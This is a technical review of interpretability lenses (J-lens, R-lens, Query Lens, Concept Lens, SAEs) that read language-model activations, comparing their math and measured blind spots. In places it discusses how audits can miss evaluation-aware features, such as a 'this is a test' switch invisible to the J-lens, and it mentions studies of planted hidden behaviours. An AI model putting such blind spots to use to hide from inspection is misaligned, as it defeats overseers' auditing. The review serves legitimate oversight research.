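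The lenses must therefore differ for other reasons. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error. The tuned lens also targets only the next token, whereas the J-lens averages over all later positions in the passage.

The Jacobian and the regression may also differ because the final layer depends on activations at other token positions, which the Jacobian holds fixed and the regression does not. Suppose h at one position and c at another are both Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the output copies c. Changing h doesn't affect the output, so the derivative with respect to h is 0, but the regression slope is 0.8 because h predicts c. In this case the regression does pick up a correlate, as the review says.

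Two results suggest that the KL loss does not fully explain what a lens shows. Anthropic's researchers built a "template lens" from the model's average activation just before it says a given word. Their method is closely related to regression and uses no KL loss, but the lens still sometimes skipped to the answer. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used English text to fit a Jacobian lens and a ridge lens, the latter by a form of least squares. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 92 percent of 80 prompts at layer 21, and for 49 percent at layer 29.

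Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the part of the gap that comes from non-Gaussian activations:

W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

where W* is the least-squares matrix and r(h) measures how far the slope of the log density at h departs from a Gaussian's. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this gap shrinks towards the output. The tuned lens's failure before full stops and line breaks points instead to the choice of target position. None of these experiments separates the causes. One way to do so would be to fit a least-squares lens to the J-lens's own target, averaged over later positions, on the same text.

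### A threshold that a derivative misses

The following example is constructed, and no one has measured these numbers in a model. A feature x is 1 if the model has worked out that the planet is Mars and 0 if it has not, each half the time. The final layer has two outputs. One passes "Mars" along, and the other is the answer "red", which a later layer switches on when x crosses a threshold:

y_Mars = x
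y_red = 5σ(20(x − 0.5))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1. When x goes from 0 to 1, y_red goes from almost 0 to almost 5, so its regression slope is about 5. The derivative of y_red, 100σ(1 − σ), is only about 0.005 at x = 0 and at x = 1, where the logistic function is nearly flat. For comparison, the last row of the table replaces x with a Gaussian variable that has the same mean and variance.

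| | Mars | red |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope, x is 0 or 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average derivative, x is 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Both methods, x is Gaussian | 1 | 3.9 |

A lens built on the regression ranks "red" above "Mars" whenever x is 1, although the model hasn't computed "red" yet. A lens built on the derivative shows "Mars". The review describes this behaviour, which depends on x avoiding the middle of the range. If x is Gaussian, some values fall near the threshold, where the derivative reaches 25. These values raise the average derivative to match the regression slope, so the derivative lens also shows "red" before the model has computed it.

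So a derivative leaves out only the later computation that barely responds to small changes. In the toy model of the previous section, the later layer was linear, and the J-lens reading was exactly the model's output.

This also creates a blind spot. If the first output is removed, x affects the model only through the threshold. The feature could then be something like "this is a test", which switches on a different way of answering. Its true effect is 5, but the average derivative understates it by a factor of about 1,100, so a J-lens would show next to nothing. Averaging over more passages would not help as long as x stays close to 0 or 1. A regression or an intervention that changed x from 0 to 1 would easily find the feature.

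The J-lens shows content that makes certain words more likely when that content becomes slightly stronger. Barez and colleagues write that the lens aims to show what a model is computing internally, not just what it will predict, which slightly overstates what it shows.

### Effects that cancel

Averaging over contexts can hide a feature even if the model responds to it smoothly. Suppose that a feature raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. It might represent that a statement is false, where some questions ask whether the statement is true and others whether it is false. The feature makes a large difference every time, but its average effect is

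½(+3) + ½(−3) = 0

and "yes" does not appear in the J-lens when the feature is active. A regression has the same problem if the two kinds of context are equally common whatever the feature's value. Any method that uses one fixed matrix per layer has to settle on a single effect for each direction.

Anthropic's researchers average the Jacobian over multiple passages to isolate the model's general disposition to talk about a concept. They argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes this disposition with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. Averaging seems to suit the concepts they tested. A J-lens averaged over only 10 passages beat the other two lenses, and more passages improved it only modestly, so those concepts probably have much the same effect in most contexts.

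*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits the Jacobian into a part that all contexts share and a part specific to each context, and shows that averaging suppresses the specific part relative to the shared one. The same happens across token positions. If a feature makes a word more likely at the next position and less likely by the same amount at the one after, the two effects cancel. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and remain similar across positions and contexts.

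Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents effects of opposite sign from canceling. In the example above, the average would be 9 instead of 0. *JLD* (2026) does this for DINOv2-S, an image model, by averaging squared responses over images and positions and keeping the 64 directions with the largest averages. But squaring discards the sign. A language-model lens built this way would show that a direction matters, but not which words it promotes, since that depends on the context.

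### Which later tokens count

The J-lens averages over the current position and all later ones, so a concept can appear in it without being a candidate for the next word. Anthropic's researchers also tried lenses that used only the current position or only later ones, and described the results as fairly consistent. The invited review interprets the same results differently, attributing most of the J-lens's advantage to later tokens and noting that the current-position lens was only mildly better than the logit lens.

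Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of task. They measured the strength of each pair of positions by the squared size of its Jacobian, and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total strength. Many strong pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involve a few hub positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones. The researchers then refitted the lens using only some of the pairs.

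| Pairs of positions in the average | Final layers that already show the next token | Places where the intermediate concept is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original J-lens) | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20 percent | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1 percent | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Current position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Leaving out either the current position or the later ones made intermediate concepts harder to find on average across the six tasks, but the tasks differed. On multi-step questions, the lens for later positions found the concept in 16.8 places (combinations of layer and token position), about as many as the full lens, while the current-position lens found it in 13.3. On order-of-operations arithmetic, the lens for later positions found the concept in only 6.2 places, compared with 12.8 for each of the others. The researchers had hoped to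 separate next-token prediction from intermediate concepts by splitting the lens, but they acknowledge that the two were more entangled than expected. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and each lens used only 200 examples.

Passage length also limits what a lens can show. Anthropic's standard J-lens uses passages of 128 tokens, so its average excludes any effect that appears only several hundred tokens later. The lens can still show a feature with such an effect if the feature has similar effects at shorter range.

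Researchers must also decide which routes from an activation to a later token to include. Changing an activation can alter both what later attention heads copy and which positions they attend to. Anthropic's researchers tested a version of the lens that holds the attention pattern fixed and so includes only the first route. Its directions sometimes had a larger causal effect than the standard ones. However, this version can't detect a feature that works purely by redirecting attention, and Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that dark content works this way.

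### The text used to fit the lens

The average also depends on the text used to fit the lens. He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, then read a single activation at layer 26 with two Jacobian lenses. The lens fitted to English text gave "London", while the one fitted to Chinese text gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

They repeated the comparison on 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens for every prompt at layer 22, and for about 65 percent at layer 31. Two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language differed on at most 10 percent of prompts at any layer tested. In Qwen, using 300 texts instead of 100 hardly changed how often the English and Chinese lenses differed. The difference therefore comes mostly from the language of the text. English and German lenses also differed, on up to 87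 percent of Qwen prompts at one layer.

This probably happens because the Jacobian depends on context. Strengthening the idea of London makes the English word more likely in an English passage and the Chinese word more likely in a Chinese one. The average therefore favours the words of whichever language the researchers chose.

This matters for claims about which language a model thinks in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports English words in the J-lens during a Chinese prompt and takes them as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. He et al. show that the words alone can't establish this. For 39 of their 80 prompts on Qwen, the reading was mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This split was less common with 300 texts. He et al. didn't test Claude, so the original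 conclusion may still be right.

The two lenses can agree on an underlying component even when their top tokens differ. He and colleagues split the rows of W_U into shared components, so that "London" and "伦敦" can share one, and checked which component contributed most to each lens's top token. At layer 26 of Qwen, the lenses had different top tokens for 51 percent of prompts but the same leading component for 75 percent. At layer 21, the leading component matched for only 26 percent of prompts, so translation between languages does not account for all of the disagreement.

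An auditor would want to know whether the same thing happens with topics. He et al. propose fitting lenses to texts that vary in how often they discuss oversight, then checking whether signs of evaluation awareness appear or disappear depending on which texts are used.

### Aiming at other parts of the model

A lens doesn't have to aim at the output. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, study individual SAE features, each of which has a direction v that it adds to the residual stream and a direction k that detects it. They write the derivative from layer ℓ to the last layer as a product over the layers in between:

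∏ (I + J_MLP)(I + J_Attn)

I is the identity matrix, which passes the feature along unchanged, and each J describes how one component responds to a small change in its input. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route through the model. Query Lens keeps all of these terms, while the logit lens keeps only the identity term, the route that bypasses every component.

For one feature from GPT-2 Small's first layer, the logit lens's top tokens include fragments such as "resil" and "ried", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

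Query Lens also has a version that runs backwards, following the derivatives from k to the input embeddings to find the words that would activate the feature. Lee and colleagues scored both versions on two tests, using each method's top 25 tokens. For the input score, they took the tokens that activate a feature most strongly in real text and measured what share of them appeared in the method's top 25. For the output score, they set the feature to high values, took the 25 tokens it promoted most, and measured what share of those appeared in the method's top 25.

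| Method | GPT-2 Small, input (%) | GPT-2 Small, output (%) | Qwen3-1.7B, input (%) | Qwen3-1.7B, output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 11.7 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 8.2 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Setting the feature to 10 | 31.4 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens, towards the output | 26.4 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Query Lens, towards the input | 39.3 | 2.0 | 21.7 | 0.6 |

The version aimed at the input is best at finding what activates a feature but nearly useless for finding what the feature promotes. An auditor who knew only the words that activate a feature could easily misjudge what it does. The output scores are low for every method, so even the best list omits most of the words a feature promotes. On Qwen, the margins of error also overlap.

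The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on output in either model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training on whole activations, which combine many features. A single feature's direction is quite different from anything the lens's translator was trained on.

The comparison also suggests that sharp thresholds are not typical of SAE features. "Setting the feature to 10" measures how the logits change when the researchers move the feature from its normal value to 10. Unlike a derivative, this can reveal a threshold between the two values. If most features worked through sharp thresholds, this method should have predicted their effects on the output better than Query Lens did, but it did slightly worse in both models. Because the features were sampled at random, the comparison provides little evidence about rare features that do have such thresholds.

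All the lenses so far add up a feature's effects along every route, which can hide a component's response. Suppose one layer responds to a feature by raising a token's score by 2, and a later layer responds by lowering that score by 2. The total derivative is zero, although both layers have used the feature. One can find such cases by computing each component's own response, J_k v, where J_k is now the Jacobian of the component at layer k.

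Lee and colleagues did this for 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small. For every pair of layers, they fitted a rank-64 linear map from the earlier layer's features to the later layer's responses. Maps that ended at the same layer overlapped far more than maps that ended at different layers, wherever the features came from. Lee and colleagues conclude that each layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. If so, a feature could strongly affect one layer and barely affect another. But their overlap measure compares the maps' column spaces, which contain the layers' responses, so it is more direct evidence about where each layer writes than about what it reads.

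## How do the layer and token position decide what is found?

The J-lens returns little but noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Either those layers contain nothing of the kind the lens is meant to detect, or they do and the lens can't read it. An auditor needs to know which, because finding nothing is reassuring only in the first case.

### Three bands of layers

Anthropic's researchers read Claude at 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they first compare the lens's own directions across layers. At each layer one can make a table K of how similar every token's J-lens direction is to every other token's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two such tables, after centering:

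CKA(K_a, K_b) = ⟨K_a, K_b⟩ / (‖K_a‖ ‖K_b‖)

The similarity score for layers a and b equals 1 if they arrange the vocabulary in the same way. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short end. In some models the change between blocks is more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

Several statistics of the lens change at about the same depths. One is the excess kurtosis of the token scores z, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

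E[(z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

This measure is zero for a Gaussian, the distribution expected of random scores, and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. It stays near zero through the first third of the layers and then rises. The researchers also checked whether the top token at one position is still on top a few positions later. In the early layers, this happens about as often as it would with shuffled positions. It becomes much more common in the middle layers and drops again in the final ones, where the lens begins to show the next token. The early J-lens directions also lie in a small subspace, so they can't separate many concepts.

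The researchers used these measurements to place the useful band between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. They call this band the workspace, after a neuroscientific theory in which a small store of information is available to the whole brain.

All of this evidence comes from the lens, and a lens that failed in early layers would produce much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge this, so they ran a test that partly avoids the problem. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. Let h_α be the resulting activation at some layer. Its position on the line between the two pure cases is

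s = (h_α − h_0)·(h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

In the early layers, s rises smoothly as α goes from 0 to 1. From around layer 38, s stays close to 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them, as if the model represented only one of the countries.

So something changes at that depth, whatever lens one uses. But the test doesn't show that earlier layers lack readable concepts. After the first few layers, the J-lens showed the country when the input was unambiguous.

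### Changing only the backward pass

Yan and colleagues attribute poor readouts in early layers to the lens. They measured the gap caused by non-Gaussian activations, which shrinks towards the output, and the error that remains even when the best possible linear map replaces the nonlinear layers. In Qwen3-8B, this second error is also largest in early layers, where the map replaces the most computation.

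The R-lens, released in August 2026, tests a narrower version of this explanation. Like the J-lens, it is one matrix per layer, and it is fitted the same way except for the backward pass, the calculation that carries derivatives from the last layer down to the layer being read. That calculation multiplies one factor per layer, so distortions can build up. The R-lens replaces some of these factors, following layer-wise relevance propagation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, lists the three replacement rules.

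The first rule concerns normalization. Many models divide a vector h by its root mean square r before each component reads it. The derivative of this step, applied to a small change v, is

v/r − h(h·v) / (d r³)

If v points along h, the two terms cancel, because making a vector longer doesn't change its normalized form. This is correct for a derivative, but it causes a problem for a lens that then multiplies the derivative by h, because what a layer computes from h can drop out of the reading. Averaging over contexts makes the cancellation incomplete. The R-lens avoids the cancellation by treating r as a constant, which leaves only v/r.

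The second rule concerns the activation function SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ is the logistic function. At z = 2, the function returns 1.76. Its derivative there is 1.09, so multiplying the derivative by the input gives 2.18, which is too high. The R-lens treats σ(z) as a constant, 0.88 in this case, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 1.76.

The third rule applies where an MLP multiplies two branches. For 3 × 2 = 6, the derivatives are 2 and 3, and multiplying each by its input gives two contributions of 6, which add up to 12. The R-lens halves both coefficients, so the contributions add up to 6.

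The J-lens's derivatives are therefore calculated correctly. They describe the effect of a small change, while the R-lens's coefficients divide up the output that a component actually produced. The rules do not change attention, and the model's forward pass is the same for both lenses.

### What the R-lens finds

The R-lens's developers tested it on five kinds of prompt: two-step questions, foreign-language prompts, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, misspelt words and rhymes. At each layer they checked whether the expected concept was among the lens's top ten tokens at a chosen position. Averaged over layers, the R-lens beat the J-lens on every open model they tested except the smallest conventional one and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many MLPs.) The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash,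 which has 284 billion parameters.

Some of the individual differences are large:

| Token being read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Appears at layer 2 | Appears at layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (Michael) | basketball | Appears at layer 4 | Appears at layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Rank 1 at layer 4 | Never appears at this token |
| "Verona" | Italy | Rank 1 around layer 5 | Rank beyond 1,000 |

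In most cases the J-lens finds the concept at a later layer, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation from layer to layer. But a few concepts seem to appear only in early layers. In a prompt that briefly mentioned Einstein, "physicists" was in the R-lens's top ten from about layer 6 to layer 17, but not in the J-lens's at any layer.

To check that the model uses these directions, the developers took 30 two-step questions and removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. When they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers, this did not hold for the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The result supports the R-lens, but the first half of a model includes layers past the 38 percent mark, where the J-lens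 already works. Also, removing a direction that lines up better with the activation changes the activation more, so the size of the edit may explain some of the difference.

The developers also trained linear probes to tell apart ten items of one kind, such as ten athletes, and noted the first layer where accuracy reached 99 percent. They used this layer as a rough bound on how early a lens could name a concept. The R-lens came much closer to the bound than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it named concepts at an earlier layer than the bound, so the bound is not strict. A probe may also separate ten athletes by their names alone, before the model has retrieved any of their sports.

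### Does this settle the dispute?

The early layers of the larger open models contain some concepts that a linear map can read and the J-lens misses, so a noisy J-lens reading in those layers is not evidence that nothing is there. None of these tests used Claude, but the gain on larger models makes it likely that Claude's early layers also contain such concepts.

Finding "Italy" on the token "Verona" at layer 2 doesn't show that the workspace starts there. "Italy" is closely associated with the word being read, while Anthropic's claim is about concepts that persist across positions and that the model can put to many uses. The ambiguous-country test suggests a real change around layer 38, and the R-lens doesn't alter that result. But the number of bands depends partly on the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, CKA gives four or five bands with J-lens directions and two or three with R-lens directions. It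 would help to repeat Anthropic's swapping and reporting experiments with R-lens directions in the first third of a model.

The improvement also isn't universal. *U-Space* (2026) scores a model's uncertainty using the J-lens directions of words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtful", read at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. On Qwen3.5, the R-lens did no better in the early layers than a J-lens fitted to the same data. That may be because the signal isn't there yet, since the marker carries no information about the reasoning before it until attention gathers it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also points out that the R-lens changes which directions stand out but adds no new vocabulary.

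In small models, the J-lens can fail at almost every layer. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer beyond 9,000th in each of the first three layers and performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

How early the J-lens finds a word also depends on the word. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the words from their antonym and translation prompts only around 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts preserves a word's consistent effects, and that a word such as "flat", with 24 senses,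 has few of these until the context makes clear which sense is meant.

The information was still in the vector, because copying in the whole vector from a prompt containing a different word made Gemma give the new word's antonym 80 percent of the time and its French translation 88 percent of the time. Swapping the two words' J-lens directions worked at most 1 percent of the time.

### Which positions go into the average

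The choice of positions matters even before anyone reads an activation, because a J-lens is an average over positions. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the standard code leaves out the first 16 positions of each passage, which act as attention sinks and have unusual statistics, and weights the rest equally.

Position pairs that are counted equally don't necessarily have equal influence. As the previous section described, a small share of pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's energy, which is Yan and colleagues' term for its squared size. Towards the output, the total energy falls and becomes more concentrated in a few pairs. Yan and colleagues regard the weaker pairs as noise, so they tried fitting the lens without them.

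Squaring exaggerates the imbalance, though. If one pair has a Jacobian ten times as large as each of nine others, it has 100/109, or 92 percent, of the energy. But the lens averages the matrices, not their squares, so if all ten point the same way, the strong pair supplies 10/19, or 53 percent, of the average. The weaker pairs still matter unless they cancel one another, and content that works only through them will be faint in the filtered lens.

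The J++ lens selects positions by a different criterion. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Their method groups the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a Jacobian J_i for each cluster. It then combines them:

J++ = w_1 J_1 + … + w_8 J_8

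The J++ lens learns a weight for each cluster of positions. The weights can be negative, and in practice they mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. If each weight were the cluster's share of the positions, the result would be an ordinary J-lens, except that the J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward rules. A final filter removes spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

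Learning the weights requires a definition of a good reading. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses training tasks with a known intermediate step, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, whereas the J-lens needs no such labels. The J++ lens is therefore aimed partly at concepts of this kind, and a cluster that is useless for finding "heart" may be useful for finding something else. However, the paper offers evidence that the lens works beyond its training tasks. The researchers planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B and decoded the resulting weight changes into words. The J++ lens put a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

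As the previous section explained, averaging over later positions keeps steady effects, such as those of a document's topic, and weakens effects that change from word to word, such as those of part of speech. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proposes a family of lenses that multiply the Jacobian for a position τ tokens ahead by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = 0, this changes nothing. With ω = π, the multipliers alternate between −1 and +1, so a feature that raises a word's score by 3 at the next position and lowers it by 3 at the position after that averages to −3 instead of 0. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, changing ω brought out features that varied at different speeds. If early layers mostly handle fast-changing, word-level information, plain averaging would add to the J-lens's trouble in those layers.

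### Reading at the wrong token

A lens that works well at a given layer can still mislead someone who reads it at the wrong token. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model can first work out "Texas". They read both lenses at the city and at the last token, "is", and then edited the vector h at each place. To swap Texas for California, they used the two words' J-lens directions, d_o for the old word and d_n for the new one, both of length 1:

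h′ = h − (h·d_o) d_o + 4 |h·d_o| d_n

They also copied whole vectors from the same prompt about another city, such as Oakland. These are the results for the 25 US questions that Gemma answered correctly:

| | City token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens has the state in its top five (median) | From layer 7 | From layer 23 |
| Logit lens has the state in its top five | From layer 22 | From layer 25 |
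| Copying the whole vector changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |
| Swapping the state gives the new capital (best layer) | 92% | 8% |

"Texas" is readable at both the city token and the last token, but swapping it for "California" redirects the answer to "Sacramento" only at the city token. At the last token, the swap made the model say "California" instead. The edit therefore did affect the output, but the model probably treated the word as a candidate answer and no longer as a step towards one. Swapping the state at the city token worked as often as copying the entire vector, and random edits of the same size never worked.

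For cities outside the US, the model evidently used the country at the city token to find the capital, but someone reading only the last token would have missed this. At the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 percent of questions, as if the model had memorised the capital directly. Yet swapping the country at the city token produced the new country's capital in 98 percent of cases.

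The best direction for an edit also depends on the token. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens is largely useless for interventions. That fits the result at the city token, where swapping the state along logit-lens directions worked for only 38 percent of US pairs. But when Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token towards a chosen word on simpler prompts, the logit-lens direction made that word the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The J-lens direction did this only from layers 22 to 30. The logit-lens direction passes almost unchanged through the residual stream to the output, while the J-lens direction represents something that later layers usually turn into the word.

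### Why the end shows the coming word

An auditor who reads only the last layers may miss the information behind a model's output, because that information is least needed there. The vector after the final layer feeds only the unembedding matrix, since no later attention heads remain to read it. A vector from a middle layer can supply information to every later position through the attention heads above it. Anything that a model stores at one token for use at another must therefore be in place before the final layer.

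In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" in earlier layers, "seven" in later ones, and the next piece of text in the final layers.

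No lens of this type could avoid the switch. The closer the reading is to the output, the less computation the Jacobian has to approximate, and at the last layer it becomes the identity matrix. There, the J-lens, the R-lens and the logit lens are identical and return the model's own prediction. Other information may still appear lower in the ranking, as it did in the image experiments described earlier, but the top entries are predictions of the next word.

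Reading only the last token has a related problem, because attention brings results to that position but not necessarily the facts used to compute them. In the Dallas example, the state does reach the last token, but too late and in a form the model barely uses.

Earlier positions can also contain conclusions that the model has not yet written down. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to think step by step and looked for the final answer in the activations before the first word of reasoning. When Gemma answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the answer first somewhere in these activations for 92 percent of single-fact questions, 43 percent of two-fact questions and 63 percent of deduction and state-tracking tasks. A plausible wrong answer of the same type ranked first at most 5 percent of the time on these tasks. On puzzles about arranging objects in order, the correct answer ranked first only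 5 percent of the time, less often than wrong answers, so Gemma apparently worked those puzzles out while writing. Zahedi and colleagues did not edit these early answers to see whether the output changed, so Gemma may not have relied on them.

Researchers who apply these lenses to new models often take the layers from the Claude results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages J-lens readings over layers 24 to 58 of the 63 it fitted, which is the 38 to 92 percent band. It does vary the token position, comparing 11 positions across the input, the reasoning and the output. *U-Space* reads three models at two-thirds of their depth. Fixing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever gives the best result, but it also repeats the J-lens's blind spot in early layers on models where nobody has checked that the band is the same.

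## What is lost when activations are described in tokens or dictionary features?

A lens that reads the right layer and token still has to describe what it finds in vocabulary tokens, while an SAE uses the entries of a learned dictionary. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, write both kinds of reading in the same way:

z = σ(D h)

Each row of D is a direction, and the corresponding entry of z is the score of the activation h along it. For the logit lens, D is W_U and σ changes nothing. For an SAE, training produces D, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. These directions are the instrument's basis, in a looser sense than in linear algebra because they usually outnumber the dimensions of h. A concept with no direction of its own may still raise several scores a little, but it would be hard to recognise from z.

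### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for a concept like *prompt injection* (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), which has no token of its own. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the concept appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. More abstract concepts may spread over so many tokens that none of them ranks high.

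Adding up the directions of a phrase's tokens doesn't solve this. The sum for "black hole" equals the sum for "hole black", and it shares the "black" component with the sum for "black coffee". A black hole also isn't a kind of hole, so the model's direction for it may be very different from the direction for "hole".

Missing tokens may also explain why some interventions fail. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and swapped one item's J-lens direction for another's. The answer changed to the correct one for the new item in 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred where the original item's direction was only weakly active, and number words were the weakest. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not match the number's token, but the experiment can't distinguish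 between these explanations.

A single token can also stand for several concepts. "Bug" has one row in W_U, whether it means an insect or a software fault. He and colleagues used the shared components of W_U's rows, described earlier, to tell such senses apart. They picked eight components for each sense of a word and used them to identify the word's sense in new contexts. In Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy averaged 89.9 percent across senses, compared with 40.8 percent when they shuffled the training labels. So the vector that reaches W_U contains information about a word's sense that is lost in the token's single score.

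### Which concept goes with which

A larger vocabulary would still leave out how concepts relate to each other. If a lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell from the list alone that the spider is the thing with eight legs. Anthropic's researchers think Claude may well organise its concepts into relations and roles that a list can't show.

The following constructed example shows how this could happen. Let a be the vector for "dog" and b the vector for "man". Suppose a model marks the one who bites by adding a copy of its vector, moved by a matrix P into directions that the lens nearly ignores, and marks the one who gets bitten by subtracting such a copy. Then

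"The dog bit the man": h = a + b + P(a − b)
"The man bit the dog": h = a + b − P(a − b)

The lens gives almost the same list for both, although a later layer that reads the P directions can easily distinguish them. An SAE could represent the difference by learning one entry for "dog as biter" and another for "dog as bitten". But it would need an entry for every pairing of concept and role, and each would be active less often than the concept itself.

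### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which extends the J-lens or R-lens to phrases. One example prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first represent the concept "black hole". In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

The method takes tokens from several parts of the lens's ranking and treats each as the possible start of a longer name. It gives the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and the model completes the name. This produces candidate names such as "black hole".

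Each candidate then needs a direction. The method inserts it into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It averages the activations over the Paris sentence and subtracts what is normally there, so that the remainder, v_C, should come from the concept. After converting v_C to the layer being read, it ranks the candidates by

cos(norm(J v_C), norm(J h))

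and ranks vocabulary tokens on the same scale. To check the directions, the researchers split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The direction derived from the pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens direction, out of 500 words, at least 98 percent of the time. Averaging the directions of the pieces managed at most 66.8 percent.

The main test used 2,400 prompts that each imply a multi-token concept without naming it. The researchers ran the prompts on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and counted a prompt as a success if its concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle band. The comparison method, Template Lens, derives its directions from a list of concepts fixed in advance, which had 38,400 entries in this test. The figures are averages over the five models.

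| Method | Concept among the candidates (%) | Concept in the top ten (%) | In the top ten when researchers add it to the candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template Lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

Concept Lens usually ranks the right concept highly when it is among the candidates, but it is often missing from them. When given the correct first token along with the prompt, the models completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time, so most misses probably occur because the method never tries that token. If so, Concept Lens misses many of the same concepts as the lens it starts from.

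The model is given the original prompt when it proposes candidates, so it could propose "black hole" from the prompt alone, even if the activation did not encode that concept. The scoring step is meant to catch this. With the candidates fixed, substituting an activation from a prompt that implied a different concept shifted the ranking towards that concept. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also moved the new answer into the model's top ten and the old one out of it in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model and lens. Random directions did this in less than 2 percent.

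Longer names can express judgements that single tokens can't. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a self-contradictory one. Concept Lens showed "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the self-contradictory one.

### What the SAE objective leaves out

An SAE doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it can learn a single direction for prompt injection. It rebuilds an activation as ĥ = b + Σ z_i d_i, where each d_i is a dictionary direction of length 1, each z_i is zero or positive, and b is a constant vector. A standard version minimises

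E[‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions penalise or cap the number of active entries.

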